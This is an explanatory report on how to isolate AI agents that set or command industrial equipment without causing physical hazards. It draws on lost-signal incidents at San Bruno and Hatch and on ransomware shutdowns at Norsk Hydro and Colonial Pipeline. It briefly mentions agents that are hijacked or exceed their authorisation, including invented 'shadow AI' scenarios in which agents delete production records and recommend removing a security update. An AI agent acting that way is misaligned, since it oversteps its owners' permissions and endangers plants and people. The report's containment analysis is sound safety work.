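# Isolating AI agents that control industrial equipment without creating physical hazards

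## Industrial control, AI agents and what isolation does

Operational technology (OT) is the computing that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the machinery of a refinery, the pumps of a waterworks or the heating system of an office block. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools. A few such agents can now change settings on running plants. If one fails, falls under an intruder's control or goes beyond what its owners authorised, the owners need containment, meaning everything they do to stop the agent from causing further harm. Isolation is the form of containment that cuts the agent's connections to other systems.

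Disconnecting a hijacked office computer mostly stops the damage. In a plant, liquids keep flowing and reactions keep giving off heat after a disconnection, and the danger depends on what controlled them before and what controls them afterward. There is no known public record of a plant accident caused by isolating an AI agent, so the evidence for the hazard is indirect. It comes from older failures in which plants lost their control signals for other reasons, and from working out what each part of a control system does when the part above it stops sending signals.

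### From the valve to the business network

In a simple example, liquid enters a tank 5 metres high, with a floor area of 2 square metres, through a motor-driven valve. A downstream process draws the liquid off at a rate that varies over the day. A sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs a machine or a process loop, repeatedly compares the measurement with a setpoint, the level the tank should hold (say 3 metres). After each comparison, the PLC opens or closes the inlet valve to reduce the difference. In the terms of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the standard US government text on the subject, this is a closed loop of sensor, controller and actuator. An actuator is any device that acts directly on the process, such as a valve, breaker or motor.

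Control loops can be nested, with one setting the target for another. A supervisory program might raise the tank's setpoint in the morning because it expects heavy demand at noon, and the PLC would then hold the new level. According to NIST, the cycle times of nested loops range from milliseconds to minutes. If the supervisory program stops, the PLC normally keeps the tank at the last setpoint it received, which is why disconnecting a higher-level system is often harmless.

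Engineers usually sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, puts the field devices (here, the level sensor and the valve) at Level 0 and the PLC at Level 1. Level 2 is local supervision, which consists of the operator's screen and the system behind it. That system is either a distributed control system, for a single site such as a refinery, or a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, for scattered sites such as pipeline stations. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks.

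Firewalls tend to separate these levels. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or lower. CISA places predictive machine-learning models mostly at Levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An LLM agent that changes the tank's setpoint must therefore either run at a lower level or connect through the firewalls, and isolation blocks that connection.

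If the tank's level sensor stuck at 2 metres, the PLC would hold the inlet open until the tank overflowed. A safety instrumented system guards against such failures. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and is meant to bring the process to a safe state, a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is under control, when some limit is passed. On the tank, it could be a float switch at 4.5 metres with its own wire to a second shut-off valve in the inlet pipe. When the float rises, that valve shuts, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers call an automatic shutdown like this a trip.

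The safety system is kept separate from the control system because any part they shared would fail for both at once. A float switch that relied on the PLC's level reading would not protect against a stuck sensor, and safety logic on the same PLC would be exposed to the same programming errors and intruders. NIST describes the traditional arrangement as physically and logically separate from the control system. It also describes newer integrated products in which the two systems exchange data, sometimes inside one device from one vendor, though the safety part must still meet the standard IEC 61511. In the traditional arrangement, a hijacked agent or a poorly handled isolation cannot disable the float switch, but with an integrated product someone has to verify this before connecting an agent.

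A safety instrumented system also protects only against the events its designers identified. For example, the float switch at the top of the tank does not stop the tank from running empty.

### What the agent may do

How much isolating an agent can disrupt a plant depends on the agent's authority, which can be divided into three levels. An advisory agent reads data and recommends changes, and an operator decides whether to enter them. Isolating it removes that advice, which may matter more than it seems if operators have come to rely on it. An agent that writes setpoints changes the target, while the PLC still controls the valve. An agent that commands equipment directly does some or all of the PLC's job, such as opening the inlet to 60%, starting the second pump or moving a batch to its next step.

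Researchers have built all of these, sometimes in one system. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on LLM agents for plants with faults, describes work ranging from choosing actions directly to supervisory coordination. One example is a 2025 system by Vyas and Mercangöz in which several agents read sensors and adjusted actuators in real time to regulate a temperature. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), one agent can propose either a setpoint adjustment or a discrete transition (a switch from one operating state to another), and the system first tests each proposal in a simulation of the plant, called a digital twin. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a test in a modular production environment where agents subscribe to events from the equipment and generate control commands in response. The degree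 of authority therefore belongs to each connection more than to the agent as a whole, since the same agent may command a conveyor but only advise on a boiler.

An agent's authority is also different from its capability. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks industrial agents on five levels, from tool assistance through cross-process autonomy to "self-evolving" agents that improve their own skills. An agent's level is a poor guide to what isolating it will do. A very capable agent with read-only access leaves nothing unfinished in the plant when it is isolated, but a crude agent that was holding a valve open leaves the valve open.

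Joakim Eriksson of the Swedish research institute RISE makes a similar point in Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*: how good an agent is depends on what its tools let it see, and how dangerous it is depends on what they let it do. Eriksson built a simulated sawmill in which agents monitored a timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the AI models tested identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm. This was only one simulated fault, but it matters for containment because an agent with write access could run a kiln wrongly for hours with nothing on the screen to prompt anyone to disconnect it.

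### Where plants use agents in 2025 and 2026

Most industrial agents seem to advise people rather than control equipment. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, judge that most deployments are still in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor equipment and flag anomalies for a person to review. Both work for an engineering firm that builds control systems, and they give no count of deployments. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment*, which looks at business software, similarly reports that agents route work orders, check parts inventories and suggest which technician to send, and that production use remains limited.

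*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) probably gives the fullest public account of an LLM agent writing setpoints on real equipment. It describes a test plant at their institute in Daejeon, South Korea, that dries air for industrial dry rooms. A PLC controls the plant's commercial chiller, air handler and desiccant unit, and several research groups use the plant daily. The agents could change setpoints only through a command gateway, a program between agent and controllers that checks, limits and can block commands. The gateway first checks whether the setting is on the list for that run and whether the value is in the permitted range. It then checks whether a person has written to the plant recently, presumably so that the agent does not work against an operator. Finally, it applies limits on the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and the waiting time between changes.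 If the command passes, the gateway writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, including those it refuses.

In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band. This is decent evidence that an LLM agent can do the job on this plant through this gateway. Fourteen runs on one test plant cannot establish how often such an agent would fail in a factory, and reaching a target doesn't show what happens when somebody removes the agent halfway through a change.

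The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a larger plant where AI agents have more authority. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several coordinated agents "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gas there for the oil company Aramco. These are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a control policy by trial and error and have little in common with a chatbot. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. It reports 10 to 15% less use of amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and steam, and about 5% less power. An Aramco executive praises the project in the release, so there is little reason to doubt that the deployment exists. The savings are Yokogawa's initial figures from an evaluation still under way, and the release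 does not describe how control passes back if an agent drops out.

The German chemicals company Evonik uses AI to advise plant operators. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. These are predictive models, not agents. Evonik's researchers published the method and report that daily steam consumption in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024, though a before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other causes. The company is now developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would move the models from advising to acting without making them more capable.

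A good deal of the remaining news consists of announcements:

- WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports a finished proof of concept by the petrochemical company Borouge and the control-system maker Honeywell in a live production environment. The gains, such as up to 20% more efficiency, are potential ones that the companies themselves infer.
- Sight Machine (2026), a software vendor, previewed "crews" of agents that begin with analysis and recommendations, after which a manufacturer can let them "directly control specific settings or steps".
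- Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", as Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* relates. Their existing deployment at a Chilean pulp and paper producer is a monitoring system.
- Honeywell plans an advisory platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. The benefit of more than $60 million a year in Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* is Honeywell's own preliminary estimate.

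These examples show what the vendors intend to sell, but none shows an agent with routine write access to a production plant. The usual plan is for the agent to start by giving advice and to get more authority later. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, recommends the same order, with a tested way to return to manual control at each stage.

Some agents may have write access that nobody granted them. For example, an engineer might install an AI assistant to analyse logs or automate reports on a laptop that has an open session with the plant's SCADA system. The assistant works with the permissions of whoever has logged in. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece, calls this "shadow AI access" and illustrates it with two invented scenarios. In the first, an agent told to speed up a laptop deletes archived production records on a shared drive. In the second,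 an agent restores a broken remote connection by recommending the removal of a security update. Neither agent operates plant equipment, and the piece gives no numbers. Krans and Idzikowski also describe engineers and operators experimenting with AI tools on their own, often without clear rules, so the practice is plausible, though nobody seems to know how common it is.

Such an agent is awkward to contain because it has no account of its own. Revoking its access also revokes the engineer's, perhaps when the plant needs the engineer most.

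### Six ways to cut an agent off

People use "isolation" to mean at least six different actions. Suppose the agent writes the tank's level setpoint through a gateway and the PLC operates the inlet valve. The table shows the state of the system just after each action. It has two entries for cutting power because that can mean using either of two very different switches.

| Action | The agent afterwards | What the PLC still has | What the inlet valve does |
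|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one permission (the level setpoint) | Runs, reads data, can still write other settings | The last setpoint it accepted | Keeps adjusting to hold that level |
| Revoke credentials (password, key or token) | Runs, but cannot log in again | The last setpoint, or a newer one if an open session survives | Keeps adjusting |
| Block the network | Runs without readings and without a way to write | The last setpoint, and silence where it may expect a signal | Keeps adjusting, unless the PLC's program reacts to the silence |
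| Freeze the agent's process | Stands still with its memory intact | As with a network block | As with a network block |
| Kill the agent's process | Gone, along with any plan it held only in memory | The last setpoint, perhaps from the middle of a sequence | As with a network block |
| Cut power to the agent's server | Gone, with everything else on that machine | The last setpoint, perhaps without a gateway or an operator's screen | As with a network block |
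| Cut power to the PLC and the valve | Runs, and may keep sending commands | Nothing, since no logic runs | Springs open or shut, or stays where it was, depending on its build |

In every row but the last, the PLC keeps a setpoint and the valve still has a controller. That is reassuring only if the setpoint is a good one. If an intruder had used the agent to raise the level setpoint to 4.4 metres, just under the float switch, the PLC would go on holding 4.4 metres after a successful isolation until someone restored the old value.

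The silence in the third row matters because engineers can program a PLC to check for a heartbeat, a regular signal from the system above it. If the heartbeat stops, a timer called a watchdog triggers a response, which might be to restore a default setpoint, sound an alarm or shut the inlet. Whoever isolates the agent also triggers that response, even if they don't know about it.

Milder actions can also cause problems. Withdrawing one permission can leave an agent able to make only part of a coordinated change. For example, an agent that manages both a tank's level and the speed of a downstream pump may keep adjusting the pump after it loses control of the level. Revoking credentials works only if something checks them. Krans and Idzikowski point out that old OT hardware has limited authentication, so the check has to happen in the gateway or a server. A PLC that accepts commands from any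 machine that can reach it will still accept them from an agent whose password has been revoked.

A network block is the action closest to the everyday meaning of isolation, but for the plant it is also a fault. The first item on NIST's list of possible OT incidents is a blocked or delayed flow of information, with loss of view and loss of control as consequences. If the agent's traffic shares a route with the operators' screens, one firewall rule can leave the people who are supposed to take over unable to see what the plant is doing. Restoring the connection creates another problem, since software that queues its commands may deliver them when the link comes back, long after they made sense. Freezing the agent has the same weakness, because an agent that resumes after an hour may act on hour-old readings. However, freezing preserves the agent's memory for investigators, while killing the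 agent would destroy it.

The risk changes if the agent commands the inlet valve directly and the PLC merely passes the position on. Suppose the level is at 3 metres, with 30 cubic metres an hour flowing in and the same amount flowing out, when someone kills the agent. The valve stays where it was, and the level holds until the downstream process slows and draws only 20. The surplus of 10 cubic metres an hour, spread over 2 square metres, raises the level by 5 metres an hour, so the liquid reaches the float switch after 18 minutes and would reach the rim after 24. If the draw rises to 40 instead, the tank is empty in 36 minutes, and the float switch does not help. As in the table's middle rows, the last instruction stays in force, but here it is a valve position, and no working control loop adjusts the valve as conditions change. A safe outcome therefore depends on a fallback controller,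 the conventional controller or operator procedure that takes over when the agent is cut off.

Stopping the agent is therefore separate from stopping the physical process. A security analyst can stop the agent remotely without knowing anything about the tank, but stopping the process takes someone who knows which valves to shut and in what order, and there is no general rule for this. Even a closed valve can create a hazard. NIST mentions valves that fail in the closed position and impair a system's cooling. It is often better to stop only the agent and let the PLC or an operator keep running the process.

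Operators can also make the reverse mistake. If they shut the tank's inlet by hand but leave the agent connected, the agent detects a falling level and may well command the valve to open again.

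## Lost signals at San Bruno in 2010 and at the Hatch nuclear plant in 2008

Two incidents that did not involve AI show what equipment can do when a control signal disappears. In 2010, valves at a gas terminal in California opened after their instruments lost power. The pressure rose, and a badly welded pipeline burst in San Bruno, killing eight people. In 2008, a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer restarted an office computer. Missing data had the same effect as a low reading in both cases, but it opened the valves in California and shut down the reactor in Georgia.

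### How the valves opened at Milpitas

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had a terminal at Milpitas that received natural gas from the north and south of California. Valves at the terminal controlled the pressure of the gas flowing into pipelines such as Line 132, which was 30 inches in diameter. On 9 September 2010, a crew was working on the terminal's uninterruptible power supply, which keeps the instruments and controls running if the mains fail.

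At 5:21 pm, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a short circuit cut the power to the instruments that measured the pipeline's pressure. The *Preliminary Report* (2010) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, says that a 24-volt power supply was delivering about 7 volts or less. At that voltage, the instruments could not send a true reading, and the valve controllers received a signal indicating very low pressure. The correct response to low pressure is to let in more gas, so the regulating valves opened fully at 5:22.

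The NTSB's preliminary report placed the failure slightly further along the chain, in the electronic signal to Line 132's own regulating valve. The valve then opened fully, as designed. In both accounts, the fault was in the signal, not the valve.

Pressure in Line 132 rose to at least 396 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about 27 bar. Alarms reached PG&E's control centre in San Francisco at 5:25, and an operator there told the crew at Milpitas, who had not noticed that the valves were open. The operators analysed the alarms within ten minutes. About 20 minutes after the alarms began, PG&E started to lower the set points of the monitor valves, which are backup valves that limit the pressure if the regulating valves fail. The pressure stayed high, so the control centre also reduced the pressure of the gas entering the terminal.

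Line 132 ruptured at about 6:11 pm in a residential area about 39 miles from the terminal. The explosion left a crater 72 feet long and threw a 3,000-pound piece of pipe 100 feet. Eight people died and many were injured, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. The process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event, was about 49 minutes. The NTSB considered the operators' first response appropriate, which makes the case more worrying, because competent people still did not regain control in that time.

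### What the lost signal caused and what the weld caused

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E's president, sets out the probable cause. In 1956, PG&E installed a substandard section of pipe with a visible flaw in its welded seam. The flaw grew to a critical size, and the pipe burst during the pressure increase that began at Milpitas. PG&E's programme for checking its pipelines had missed the defective section. Regulators had also exempted older pipelines from pressure tests, which in the NTSB's view would probably have revealed the defect.

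A sound pipe would almost certainly have held despite the lost signal. PG&E gave the line's maximum allowable pressure as 400 psig, and in 2008 it had deliberately raised the pressure to that level without a rupture. If the 2010 peak was near the 396 psig that the CPUC reports, the line burst at a pressure PG&E considered acceptable. Without the lost signal, the flawed pipe would probably have survived that evening, but some later rise in pressure might have burst it.

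The pipe therefore burst when it did because the lost signal led to a rise in pressure, but a rise of this size was enough to burst it only because the weld was defective. The loss of the signal did not kill eight people by itself. With a sound pipe, the same electrical fault would have briefly disrupted work in the control centre and perhaps led to an internal report.

Separate problems prolonged the fire. Gas fed the break from both sides, and the nearest shut-off valves, about 1.5 miles apart, had to be closed by hand. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow, which the NTSB called excessive. The control centre could have reduced the flow earlier by remotely closing valves at another station. But at 7:25 pm, one of its operators still preferred to have mechanics close the line valves by hand, to cut off as few customers as possible. Two minutes later, a supervisor at the scene asked for the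 remote valves to be closed, and the operator closed them.

### The unanswered question about the valves

The San Bruno investigation's findings about preparation are probably the most useful part for anyone planning to isolate an agent. The work permit indicated that the terminal would not function normally but did not explain how, and the space for the sequence of operations was blank. At 3:36 and 4:03 pm, the technician at Milpitas phoned the control centre to ask whether the valves on the incoming lines would fail closed and whether the station could go into bypass during the work. These were the right questions, but someone should have answered them before the work began.

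After the first unexpected power losses, the crew started troubleshooting without telling the control centre. At 7:05 pm, almost an hour after the rupture, an operator in San Francisco still believed that the work "wasn't supposed to affect anything". According to the NTSB, a risk assessment beforehand might have led PG&E to reduce the upstream pressure or lock the regulating valves in position during the work. Either precaution could have prevented the accidental rise in pressure.

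The crew at Milpitas was doing scheduled work and had hours to ask what would happen. A security team that discovers a hijacked agent may have only minutes, so it would need the answers written down in advance.

A security team isolating an agent would need to know whom to call at the plant. The NTSB found that nobody was clearly in command at PG&E's control centre after the rupture. Several operators phoned the same supervisor without knowing that a colleague had already reached him, and staff spent a large part of the first 90 minutes briefing other employees by telephone. The engineer responsible for the control systems had gone home and did not reach the Milpitas terminal until about 9 pm. The NTSB thought that making one operator the sole contact for Milpitas would have helped, because the others could then have watched the rest of the network. A single contact would also help when isolating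 an agent, because the person talking to the security team can't also watch the whole plant.

### The restart at Hatch

On 7 March 2008, an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the technology at Hatch, installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update would synchronise data between the two. According to Krebs's *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2008), a Washington Post article that cites a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, restarting the computer also reset data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the level of the water that cools the reactor's fuel and triggered a 48-hour emergency shutdown of Unit 2.

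On this account there was no shortage of water, so this was a spurious trip, a shutdown triggered without a real danger. A company spokeswoman said that the emergency systems had performed as designed and that the plant was never in danger. The company had an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events fits her description. A newspaper summary is weaker evidence about the plant's exact logic, such as which values the restart reset and which safety function responded to them.

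Company technicians knew that certain computers on the business and control networks could communicate in both directions. But Krebs reports that the engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronised data between them, or that restarting one machine would force a reset on the other. To the engineer, this was an ordinary restart of a monitoring computer, but because of the link it also changed the control system.

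The company later physically removed the connections between its control and business systems, according to a note from the magazine Spectrum that Media Monarchy (2008) reposted. This is sensible if the office computer only needs to display data, since the plant can export the data in one direction. It would not work for an agent that has to write setpoints, because the agent needs a path into the control system. Its owners have to find out in advance what else depends on that path.

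### Fail open, fail closed or hold the last value

Engineers can design a valve to fail open, fail closed or stay where it was (hold the last value) when its signal disappears. The tank from the previous section can illustrate the difference. Its level is 3 metres, its floor area is 2 square metres, and 30 cubic metres flow in each hour while the same amount flows out. Suppose the inlet valve lets in 60 cubic metres an hour when fully open, and nobody intervenes after the signal is lost.

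| Inlet valve | Flow in (m³ per hour) | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens fully | 60 | Rises 15 metres an hour | Reaches the float switch at 4.5 metres after 6 minutes |
| Closes | 0 | Falls 15 metres an hour | Tank is empty after 12 minutes |
| Stays put | 30 | Steady while demand is steady | Drifts up or down once demand changes |

The worst result depends on what the tank is for. If it holds acid, an overflow is probably worse than an empty tank, so the inlet should fail closed. If it supplies cooling water to a reaction that gives off heat, an empty tank could lead to an explosion, so the inlet should fail open. Similarly, *Control Valve Fail-Safe Modes Explained*, a page from the valve manufacturer Forbes Marshall, says that valves on pipes carrying cooling water to a heat-producing process must fail open, and valves on pipes carrying fuel to a burner must fail closed.

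Holding the last value usually gives more time to respond, but that value might have been right only for a moment. If the signal disappears while the valve is wide open to refill the tank, holding the last value has the same effect as failing open. A held reading can mislead the operator because it looks normal on the screen while the real level changes.

The two incidents show why no single rule for lost signals works. At Milpitas, holding the valves in position, one of the precautions the NTSB suggested, would have avoided the pressure increase. At Hatch, holding the last water reading would have prevented an unnecessary shutdown, but the safety system could not then have detected a real loss of cooling water. A reactor's designers therefore have good reason to treat a lost signal as an emergency.

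Failing closed at Milpitas would have protected the pipe but might have cut off gas to many customers. Shutting off gas to homes is itself hazardous because pilot lights go out and unburned gas can escape when the supply returns. The technician who asked whether the valves would fail closed may have had this in mind. Gas companies can let a regulating valve fail open if a backup reliably limits the pressure, so the choice for one valve depends on the condition of the equipment around it.

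A better control system would distinguish a missing reading from a low one. Many industrial instruments signal the bottom of their range with a current of 4 milliamps and the top with 20, so a current near zero indicates a fault. The controller's program has to check for this, and someone has to decide how it should respond. Cla-Val's *Power failure options*, the manual for one electronic valve controller, lists several settings for a failed transmitter signal: switch to a second transmitter, leave the valve in its last position, open or close it at a controlled rate, or bring in a separate hydraulic control. Switching to a second transmitter is the most attractive because it gives the controller a true reading again, but it requires a second instrument that the same fault has not disabled.

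### When the missing signal comes from an agent

The label on a valve can mislead someone trying to predict what isolating an agent will do. According to Control Global's *How can self-regulating pressure regulating valves be made to fail closed?*, a specification has to state exactly what fails, such as the power or the signal. The textbook section *Valve Failure Modes* explains that electrically driven valves typically stay in their last position when they lose power, while a large spring can push a pneumatic or hydraulic valve open or closed when it loses air or oil pressure.

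Isolating an agent normally leaves a valve's air and electricity on, so the spring doesn't move the valve. Unless a watchdog responds when the agent's signals stop, the valve may hold its last position, as the tank's inlet did when someone shut down the agent. A valve marked "fail closed" on the plant's drawings could therefore stay open after the agent is isolated.

An agent that only writes setpoints leaves the PLC with its own working instruments, so isolating it does not create a false low reading like the one at Milpitas. An agent that supplies a measurement is much closer to the Milpitas case. For example, an agent might estimate a chemical's concentration from other readings, and a PLC might add more of the chemical whenever the estimate is low. If the PLC's program treats a missing estimate as zero, isolating the agent will make the PLC open the dosing valve, much as the regulating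 valves opened at Milpitas. A similar electrical fault could also occur if someone isolates an agent by switching off a cabinet that also powers the plant's instruments.

Hatch is also closer to an agent's isolation because a security team will often act on a server or a business-side account, as the engineer at Hatch did, and may not know which plant functions depend on it. But the restart at Hatch also reset data inside the control system, whereas cutting a connection only stops new data from arriving. The restart is more like bringing an agent back, since an agent that restarts with an empty memory might write zeros or default values to the plant before it has read the current ones. A command gateway should block these writes, and plants should test that it does before relying on it.

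These two incidents don't show how likely an isolation is to cause harm. Both are known because something went badly enough to attract investigators or reporters, and nobody counts the lost signals that operators barely notice.

### Risks after a successful trip

Designing every plant to shut down whenever a signal is missing would still carry some risk. The Hatch reactor shut down and nobody was hurt, but Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist whom Krebs consulted, argued that even a correct automatic shutdown challenges a plant's safety systems. Each shutdown requires them to work, and one of them might fail. Nuclear fuel also keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the cooling must keep running.

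Once a plant has stopped, someone must also start it again. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, warns that startups and shutdowns are significantly more hazardous than normal operation. They involve many unusual procedures and can put the equipment in unexpected conditions. CSB's *Safety Digest* gives two figures, both from other publications:

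- Incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The figure comes from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored organisation, which cites a 1992 collection of large property losses in the oil and chemical industries.
- Half of the process safety incidents in refining occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. This figure comes from a 2010 study.

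The first figure is more than 30 years old and is based on accidents expensive enough to enter a list of large losses. It's also unclear what "five times more often" means. The CSB adds that a majority of incidents happen during startup, although startup is only a small part of a plant's life. If the hourly rate were five times higher during startup, startup would have to take up more than a sixth of the operating time to account for a majority of incidents, which is more than a small part. The figure may compare numbers of incidents instead of hourly rates.

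The refining figure is easier to interpret, but it also requires an estimate of how much time refineries spend in these unusual conditions. If a refinery spent a tenth of its time in them and had half of its incidents then, the hourly incident rate would be nine times the normal one. The tenth is only an illustration, and a smaller share would make the ratio higher. Neither figure separates emergency trips from planned shutdowns, so they don't give the risk of a trip that follows an agent's isolation. They do support the weaker claim that an hour of stopping or starting is riskier than an hour of steady running.

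The CSB clearly regards forced shutdowns as part of the problem. It recommends written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown, and in 2017 it issued an alert about restarting plants that had shut down for Hurricane Harvey (ISHN, *Chem facilities urged to be careful with startups after hurricane*, 2017).

A plant can also be dangerous while it is shut down, as an accident at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, showed. Workers had shut down a 145-foot distillation column and believed it was isolated, but it still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, which was being heated by steam leaking through manual valves. After five weeks, in October 2002, the chemical decomposed in a runaway reaction and the column exploded, injuring three people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board advises operators to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby,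 and not to rely on a single closed valve, because it may leak. If the agent was monitoring these readings, someone has to take over once it is isolated, even if the plant has stopped.

In August 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two people. The unit had been out of service for a long time while the company replaced the vessel and upgraded the control system. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new controls. The accident did not involve a lost signal, and the company had time to prepare for the restart. Operators who had always run a unit with an agent could face a similar difficulty with less warning, because they would have to restart it with controls they rarely used.

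## Manual operation at Norsk Hydro in 2019 and a precautionary shutdown at Colonial Pipeline in 2021

Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline cut off their own systems deliberately, unlike Milpitas and Hatch, where the signals were lost by accident. Both companies were responding to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, kept its smelters running partly by hand. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, stopped its whole pipeline for about five days. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both raised the question of whether people can do the work of the missing computers, which also arises when an agent is isolated.

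### What stopped at Hydro and what kept running

The attack began in the early hours of 19 March 2019 and, according to Hydro, affected its entire global organisation, though the effect on production varied widely. A spokesman quoted in ProgramBusiness' *One of the World's Largest Aluminum Producer Hit by Major Cyberattack* (2019) said that the potlines, the rows of cells where smelters make the metal, had moved to manual mode where possible. The company had temporarily stopped its extrusion plants, which press heated aluminium into shapes such as window frames. Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) adds that the Norwegian smelters ran partly by hand "to avoid becoming affected", so manual operation there was at least partly a precaution.

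The table combines Hydro's status updates with the Reuters figure for the extrusion business.

| Business area | What it makes | 21 March 2019 | 12 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite & Alumina | Raw material for the smelters | Normal | Normal |
| Primary Metal | Aluminium from smelters | Normal, with more manual operation | Normal, with more manual operation |
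| Rolled Products | Aluminium sheet | Mostly normal, with a few exceptions | Normal, with more manual operation |
| Extruded Solutions | Shaped parts for carmakers, builders and others | 50% of capacity | Close to normal |

The smelters' entry is the same on both dates and in Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. Hydro's staff therefore kept up the extra manual work for more than three weeks without a reported loss of output. Hydro also said on 21 March, two days into the attack, that no safety incidents had been reported. Although this was early and the company was describing its own performance, the statement is decent evidence that a large industrial company can lose much of its computing without an accident.

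The extrusion business recovered more slowly. A week after the attack, its three largest units were back to 70–80% of normal production, but the fourth, Building Systems, was "almost at a standstill", according to Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusions production back to 70%–80% rate* (2019). Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 1* described the extrusion business as "close to normal", with many workarounds, but output still seems to have been noticeably below normal. Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* reports similar wording from the company alongside an average output of 85%, and about 60% at Building Systems.

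In early April, most of Hydro's operations were producing at or near normal levels, but reporting, billing and invoicing were still delayed, according to *Norsk Hydro's production near normal after cyber attack*, a news report that Winant (2019) forwarded to a security mailing list. Hydro had said it would not pay the attackers. Instead, its staff checked every PC and server and rebuilt the encrypted ones from back-ups. The company had 35,000 employees in 40 countries and several thousand servers, and on 12 April it still could not say that its IT was back to normal. It later estimated the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time, with the largest losses in the extrusion business.

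### Why the smelters could not stop

An extrusion press can finish its current piece of metal and then sit idle. The delay costs money, but the press will usually start again.

An aluminium smelter can't sit idle like this. In each of its cells, a strong electric current passes through alumina (aluminium oxide) dissolved in a bath of molten salt at about 950°C. The current separates the aluminium from the oxygen and keeps the cell hot. If it stops, the bath begins to solidify, and after some hours both the bath and the liquid aluminium beneath it may freeze. Workers then have to break out the solid material and restart the cells a few at a time, which can take months, and some cells need a new lining first. The cells of a potline are wired in series, so a loss of power affects all of them at once.

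A smelter's safe state is usually to keep running. Hydro could take computers off the network because this did not interrupt the current to the smelting cells. The cells still needed regular additions of alumina and adjustments to their electrodes. Computers normally manage both, but local equipment and experienced workers can keep the cells running for a time, probably less efficiently. A security team that isolated an agent by cutting power to a whole control room could damage a smelter far more than the ransomware did.

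### Why Colonial stopped the pipeline

Colonial's pipeline is 5,500 miles long, carries about 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day, and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On the morning of 7 May 2021, the company discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its business systems. The attackers had apparently got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

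The best public account of the decision to shut down the pipeline is the sworn testimony that Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, gave at a Senate hearing a month after the attack. The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs printed it in *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Blount credited the control room supervisor with the decision, but at another point he described it as his own and the employees'. The two versions are compatible if the supervisor acted first and management agreed. Blount also mentioned the company's "stop-work authority", a common industrial rule that lets employees halt work they consider unsafe without first asking a manager.

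Investigators found the attack only on the business network, and by the time of the hearing they had no confirmed evidence that the intruders had reached the operational technology. But nobody at Colonial knew this on the Friday morning. A senator asked whether an intruder could have changed the pressure or flow in the pipeline, and Blount replied that the company probably did not know for days. Staff were also not sure that the attack was confined to computers, so they drove more than 29,000 miles along the pipeline, over five times its length, and doubled the usual inspection flights to look for physical damage.

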